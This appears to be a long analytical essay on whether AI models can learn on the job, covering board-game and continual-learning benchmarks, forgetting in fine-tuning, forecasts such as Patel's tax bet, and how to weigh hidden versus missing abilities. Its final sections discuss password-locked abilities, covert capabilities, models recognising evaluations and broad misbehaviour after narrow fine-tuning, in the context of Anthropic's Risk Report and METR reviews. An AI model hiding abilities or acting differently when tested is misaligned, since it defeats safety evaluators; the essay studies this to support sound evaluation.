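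In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's profile of its researcher Benjamin Ou. It had found a card that lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and slow travel that make the game hard. The best human player had also exploited the card, but earlier models had used it without identifying how powerful it was. Epoch banned the card on 22 September to measure skill at the whole game rather than whether a model finds "one weird trick". In tests, the ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models.

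In most jobs, finding such a trick would count as excellent work. A judge in September could say that Astra had discovered by itself something that its predecessors had missed. But the perfect scores alone don't show that it learned the trick from practice. Astra had a database of every card and might have seen the card's value before its first game, which would make it better at reading rules rather than at learning. The way to find out was to compare a run with practice to one without, and a judge who had seen only the scores should have left the question open.

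By October, when it replied to the auditors, Epoch AI had measured the largest gain so far. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch's staff also saw that the more capable models kept better notes. Frontier models now scored above the median human participant on average, and occasionally as high as the best one.

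The five-objective gain comes from one of several combinations of settings. By then Epoch had cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five and added a harness that lets a model hand games to up to four subagents. It had also clarified the prompt and banned the card, so part of the difference from July may come from changes to the test. Those changes would not easily explain gains of two or three objectives in several models, however, because each model's gain compares two scores under the same rules.

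In October, a judge could say that some models learn a complicated game from practice, using only their own notes. The July verdict on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may still have been correct. The first guide, a different compaction setting and 30 playthroughs all failed to make those models learn, and the gains appeared when developers released new models. The newer models seem to have an ability that the older ones lack, which doesn't fit the idea of a simple handicap. It doesn't fit Patel's view of prompts and notes either, because the newer models improved with fixed weights by reading their own notes.

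### Learning in six kinds of work

One board game might happen to suit some models, but *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning in six fields: software engineering, signal processing, disease outbreaks, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. (Its short name, CL-Bench, is also used by an unrelated test.) Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task. Each task is a series of problems with a shared hidden structure that a model can discover only by working through them.

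In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with deliberately obscure labels. A column named "vrf", for example, shows whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher when it uses fewer. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to notice which of its lessons are out of date.

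The learning gain here is again the difference between a system with experience and the same system without it. Asawa and colleagues divide it by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.30 without experience and 0.475 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1, has gained 0.175 out of a possible 0.70, or 25%. The normalised score, by contrast, measures how well the system did overall. It sets GPT-5.4 without experience at 0% and a perfect result at 100%. These are the averages over the six tasks for two models with different kinds of memory:

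| Model | Memory | Normalised score | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Everything kept in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which compacts | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model updates | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything kept in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
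| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model updates | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than using systems built to manage memory. The evidence is clearest for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain context and gained less than half as much. It is less clear for Mem0, which gained the same as plain context, and the margin of error on GPT-5.4's plain-context result is about nine points either way. Still, none of these memory systems beat plain context by a convincing margin.

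A model's general ability did not determine how much it learned. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5% with plain context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and finished below the zero point on the overall score. Learning also varied greatly between tasks. Sonnet learned quickly in sales forecasting and in the signal-processing task, where it had to keep a map of radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods, but it gained almost nothing in poker, software engineering or the disease studies. Models seemed to follow misleading correlations in the disease studies, although the experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

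Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. To study this, Asawa and colleagues split each gain into two parts, one from the first problem after a change such as the database migration, where an agent has to rely on what it already knows, and one from the later problems, where it can adapt. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most old knowledge but adapted less well, while agents with everything in context adapted quickly. When GPT-5.4 used plain context, almost none of its gain survived a change, so it seems to have learned the current conditions and lost the general lessons.

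These results don't conflict with the EBR-bench finding that most models do better when their history is compacted sooner. The series in Continual Learning Bench are only tens of problems long, so an agent can often keep its whole history in context. Ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* are far too long for that, so the model has to depend on its summaries and notes. Most jobs last longer than either. The success of plain context is therefore encouraging for tasks like learning a customer's database in an afternoon, but it is little evidence about whether a model could know the company after six months.

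The best gain in the table, 25%, is also an early figure, because the models tested came out by April 2026, before the ones that learned from practice in EBR-bench. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights.

### Forgetting

A network stores its abilities in shared weights, so a change that improves one ability can damage another. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results, and it has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, raising it from 1 to 3. The model now outputs 3 for (1, 0), but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

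The model could have answered both questions correctly with weights of 3 and −1, and training would have reached those weights if the developer had mixed the old example in with the new one. Mixing in old examples is the standard remedy, but it takes a lot of compute for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and no developer can repeat all of that training after every working day. The developer has to choose which old abilities to rehearse and may not notice the loss of the others.

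Training can also change a model's behaviour more broadly than intended. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to bring up goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. In other experiments, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave more broadly. An employee who learns that one client likes jokes doesn't start joking with all of them, but an update to shared weights can affect how a model treats every client unless the training teaches it to distinguish between them. A company could keep a separate set of changes for each customer, but it would then lose the pooled experience from which Patel expects so much.

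Researchers have reduced forgetting in experiments. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a network with a large table of memory slots, of which any piece of text uses only a few. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text does. The model's score on an older set of general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the new facts equally well but cut that score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%.

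*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move what a model learns from its context window into its weights. The model first answers with a worked demonstration in its context. The researchers then train the same model to answer the same way without the demonstration. The answers it gave with the demonstration are closer to what it would normally write than the demonstration itself is, so training on them disturbs its other abilities less. A model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

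A company could run such training regularly without an elegant solution to continual learning. A comment on Patel's essay describes how this happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the commenter co-wrote. The developer in the scenario adds a fine-tuning run every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work, until better methods replace these runs.

That would still leave out part of what Patel's editors do. Lin and colleagues gave their model the facts to learn, and Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the demonstrations. An editor has to work out which of the day's many small decisions pleased the audience, often from only a remark by Patel, and then decide whether the lesson applies to the next episode.

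## Turning a diagnosis into a forecast

An employer who hears that models cannot yet learn a job by doing it will want to know when they will be able to. Whether the ability is hidden or missing does not directly answer that, because a hidden ability may stay hidden if nobody builds a product that uses it, and developers may supply a missing one within months. Past predictions give some idea of how long each takes, although the record is short and some of the best-known bets will not be settled for years.

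### How the dated predictions have done

Longer thinking was the first to arrive of the three changes that Aschenbrenner expected in June 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, later that year. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay that scores his predictions, credits him with foreseeing a kind of model that did not yet exist. He had left OpenAI only that spring, when the company was probably already working on o1, so he may have known more than his readers. The essay allows for this but argues that long thinking was not yet the consensus even inside the AI companies. He was right about the timing but less clearly right about the diagnosis, because the models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which seems to teach some new abilities as well as reveal existing ones.

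Computer access has improved but is still incomplete. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit, and takes about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work, Astra scores 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models have made the least visible progress on onboarding. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes from one context window to the next and search the old windows for details that the notes left out. But when Epoch AI gave leading models the briefing that a new employee would get, none reliably did the work to Epoch's standard. It is not yet 2027, Aschenbrenner's main date for a model that can do an AI researcher's job.

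On the sceptical side, Dwarkesh Patel offered two even-odds bets in June 2025. One was that by 2028 an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the return. The other was that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

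Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel to expect an agent that could do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. He doubted it for three reasons:

- An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly, which makes practice slow and expensive.
- The internet holds a vast amount of text but few recordings of people using computers.
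- Simple ideas take a long time to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, although the idea of training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds obvious.

People usually reply to the first of these that tax work breaks down into small, common steps, such as finding an invoice or copying a total, and that a program can check most of them. That makes practice easier to provide, but an agent still has to notice which invoice is missing.

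A co-author of *AI 2027* responded to Patel's other bet with a much earlier date, giving even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. The co-author expected AI to become better than people at programming first, and then to speed up the research that continual learning needs. Much of the four-year difference therefore comes from a disagreement about how fast research will go, which tests on today's models can't settle.

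### Whether the tax bet is already won

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form American employers use to report a worker's wages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists this among the demonstrations and adds that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

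This falls far short of Patel's bet. A W-2 is a single document with the figures in labelled boxes, whereas a business owner has to collect the documents, decide which purchases count as business expenses, ask other people for whatever is missing, and file. OpenAI notes that the clips on its launch page are edited excerpts, so they give little indication of how often the model fails or needs help.

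A pilot project earlier in the year is better evidence. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. It processed 7,000 returns in one tax season. At launch, it filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly on a quarter of returns. Six weeks later, it did so on 86%. The accountants saved about a third of their preparation time.

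Tax AI's best accuracy was 97%. If that is the accuracy per field and errors are independent, a return with 50 fields would be entirely correct only about 22% of the time. Accountants uploaded the files, added notes on each client, corrected the draft and approved it, and these are the parts of the job that Patel's bet is mostly about.

The project is also relevant to Patel's other bet, because the system improved with use. It recorded every correction, and when one kind kept recurring, Codex proposed a change to the software and tested it. But engineers reviewed the changes, and the first difficult subject, income from rental property, took about six weeks and a lot of their time. The accountants' corrections therefore led to lasting improvements in the system, but through a process that people had designed for this one kind of work. No engineering team would build such a process for Patel's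 laboratory worker, who has to learn to recognise one kind of cell on one laboratory's slides.

A fair way to settle the tax bet would be to give an agent and a general manager the same accounts and passwords for several small firms, allow the manager a week, and have an accountant compare the returns without knowing who prepared which.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

Most arguments about unhobbling contain no probabilities, which makes them hard to score. The blog Planned Obsolescence is an exception. In January 2026 its author, who works at METR, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position on 13 August:

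| Field | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival standard | Not done |
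| Game design | Make a basic two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

The stated odds imply that AI will manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. With four and a half months to go, it had probably managed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, so the forecasts look slightly cautious. The author judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Forecasts of software ability were further off. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called them "much too conservative" weeks after they were made.

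Ten tasks are too few to show that someone's probabilities are reliable, and some of the verdicts are uncertain. The author relied heavily on Claude Fable and GPT Sol to score the tasks, and Fable counted the four-minute film as done until a search for examples found only simpler scenes.

The failures are more informative than the total. Current agents seem able to do every part of planning a party, but the author could not find a good example of one that had planned a whole party. The author expected poor reliability and judgment to cause real trouble with the wedding. Like Patel's tax bet, these tasks involve other people who answer late, change their minds or misunderstand, and a program can't easily score the result.

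### Sorting gaps by the work they need

A forecaster who finds that an ability is missing needs some idea of how hard it will be to supply. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort the gaps between models and people into three categories:

- Routine work is incremental research and engineering that uses known methods.
- A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models.
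- A paradigm shift changes the whole field, as pretrained transformers did.

They define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. They think routine work will close nearly all the remaining gaps. The exception is continual learning, on which both models scored zero and which they expect to need a standard breakthrough but not a paradigm shift. Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

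Khoja and Hiscott have good evidence that closing a gap is routine work where scores were already rising. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. Their evidence is weaker for intuitive physics. On a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing, so there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott argue that general progress tends to raise scores on many tests, which is true but would justify calling almost any gap routine.

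Another useful reason to call a gap routine is that one developer has already closed much of it. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test, while Anthropic's models gave far fewer, so known methods could evidently reduce guessing. In 2026, developers' models still differed widely in how often they guessed. A forecaster can be confident that a company could fix such a weakness and still be wrong about when it will, because the company may prefer more right answers to fewer wrong ones.

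Continual learning is the least certain of their placements. They cite the attention AI companies are giving it and a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that several existing ideas come close, though Amodei has an interest in sounding hopeful. They dismiss the use of long context windows as a "capability contortion" that would not work over weeks or months. Since then, some models have begun to improve at Epoch's board game by reading their own notes, with no change to their weights. Routine work may close the gap if notes are enough for most jobs, but Khoja's breakthrough will still be needed if people's skills depend on something that notes can't hold.

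### Limits that fell, and limits that people forgot

In six months, AI models went from struggling at Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, which may be an example of a handicap that disappeared. SpireClimb, Epoch's benchmark for the game, requires a model to play by clicking on a screen.

But the models that won in October were newer than the ones that had struggled in the spring, so their success does not show that the older models had a latent ability. Their additional training may have given them an ability the older models lacked. To find out whether the older models had it, Epoch would have to rerun them with a better harness, a strategy guide or a little fine-tuning.

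Another project heavily adapted its harness to the game, but according to Planned Obsolescence, the project's agents won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games at the hardest difficulty of the original game. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the adapted harness alone was not enough for the other project's agents to win at the higher difficulty.

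The newer models might have improved because they had read more about the game, which is nearly ten years old. To check, the researchers also tried its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest difficulty, which is easier than the original's. Top human players win about 95%. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

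SpireClimb shows that a missing ability may be only one or two model releases away. Someone who correctly judged in the spring that the models lacked the skill, but predicted that it would take years to develop, would have been wrong by the autumn.

It would also be a mistake to expect every limit to fall this quickly, because the examples people remember are not a fair sample. Epoch AI says that for benchmarks like its board game, it looks for games where AI systems "start out weak" but where nothing obvious prevents them from improving. AI systems will usually fail a test chosen this way when it comes out and improve soon afterwards. ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to solve its puzzle games would need far more exploration than people do, but that expectation held for only about half a year.

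Lists of current failures have the opposite bias, because solved problems drop off them. Suppose that critics name 20 new weaknesses every year, of which 15 last one year on average and five last ten. The list will eventually hold about 15 short-lived weaknesses (15 × 1) and 50 long-lasting ones (5 × 10). The long-lasting ones will make up 77% of the list but only 25% of the weaknesses that critics name. A sceptic who looks at the list will therefore think that most weaknesses persist, while an optimist who looks at newly named ones will think that most soon disappear.

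Both are right about their own samples. The age of a weakness is therefore useful evidence of how hard it will be to fix. A weakness that has lasted through several generations of models, such as poor judgment on open-ended work, is more likely to be hard to fix than one first seen on a recent benchmark.

The choice of tasks to forecast can also make AI look more capable than it is. The forecaster admits to having picked tasks for the ten forecasts partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks suit AI unusually well, because developers can often train a model on a task if they can define success exactly.

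### From test results to a probability

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether an AI agent will be able to handle a household claim, from the first phone call to the payment, by about the end of 2028. The best current model fails, even after the company has tried better prompts, a better harness and training on 50 past claims. All the numbers that follow are assumptions, meant to show how they combine.

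1. **Was the ability hidden?** Before the tests, the company put the chance at 40%. The same tests unlocked 80% of the abilities in models that researchers had locked with passwords. Abilities that are hidden naturally may be harder to find, so the company assumes a detection rate of 60%. The chance that the ability is there and the tests missed it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that it is missing is 0.6. After the failed tests, the chance that it is hidden is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.6), or 21%.
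2. **If it is missing, what would it take?** The company guesses that routine work would be enough in 50% of such cases, that 40% would need a standard breakthrough and that 10% would need a paradigm shift.
3. **How soon would each fix come?** It assumes that routine work closes half of all such gaps every year, which gives 75% in two years. Khoja gave even odds over about 3.2 years, which at a steady rate is about 35% in two years, so the company uses that for a breakthrough. (Khoja himself seems to expect progress to speed up, because a steady rate would give 68% by the end of 2030 and he says 80%.) The other figures are guesses.

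| Reason for the failure | Probability after the tests | Fixed within six months | Fixed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability | 21% | 60% | 90% |
| Missing, needs routine work | 39% | 29% | 75% |
| Missing, needs a breakthrough | 32% | 10% | 35% |
| Missing, needs a paradigm shift | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a fix | | 27% | 60% |

The overall chance is the sum of each row's probability multiplied by its chance of a fix. For two years, that is 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.35 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 0.60.

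The failed tests lowered the chance of a fix within two years by only seven points, from 67% to 60%. They lowered the chance of a fix within six months from 35% to 27%, a proportionally larger drop, because few missing abilities arrive that quickly. If the tests are assumed to find only 30% of hidden abilities, instead of 60%, the two-year chance rises to 64%.

The guess about the kind of work needed matters much more. If the company thought that only 20% of missing abilities needed routine work, 50% needed a breakthrough and 30% needed a paradigm shift, the two-year chance would fall to 46%. Two people who agree about every test result can still differ by 14 points, so they should focus their discussion on that guess. They could improve it by looking at whether scores on similar tasks are already rising, whether any developer has solved the problem, and whether a program can check the work.

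### What each mistake costs

An investor who mistakes a missing ability for a hidden one usually loses money. Suppose a start-up needs $1 million to sell the insurance agent, and its money will run out in six months. If the agent works by then, the investor makes a profit of $1.5 million, and otherwise loses the whole stake. With the table's 27% chance, the investment loses about $320,000 on average. An investor who is sure that the ability is only hidden would use 60% instead and expect a profit of $500,000. The opposite mistake only means missing a profit, though that can also be expensive for a company whose competitors don't miss it.

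A safety evaluator has more to lose by mistaking a hidden ability for a missing one. Suppose the same tests gave the same results for a dangerous ability, such as planning an attack on a power grid, so the chance that it is hidden is again 21%. If it is hidden, there is an even chance that somebody will unlock it after release, and the harm would be $1 billion, then the expected harm is about $105 million. Precautions that cost $10 million and prevent the harm are clearly worth it.

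Precautions stop being worthwhile only when the chance of a hidden ability falls below 2%. If that chance starts at 40%, a negative result would lower it that far only if the evaluator's tests find about 97% of hidden abilities. The same result can therefore be enough to deter an investor while the evaluator still has reason to keep the precautions in place.

The safety case for Anthropic's strongest models depends partly on this judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its first supporting claim was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. It also warns that they could change suddenly as models get larger, and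 that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company thinks.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

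This verdict is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the ability is missing. In June, METR's own tests had failed to find an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report, could do on software tasks. In November, METR separately reviewed the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously, with much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

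A model that is safe because it has good safeguards may stay safe with a better harness, but one that is safe because it lacks an ability could become unsafe with a better harness, a small amount of fine-tuning or the next release. Evaluators who rely on a missing ability should date their verdict, record how hard they looked for the ability, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the best elicitation methods change.
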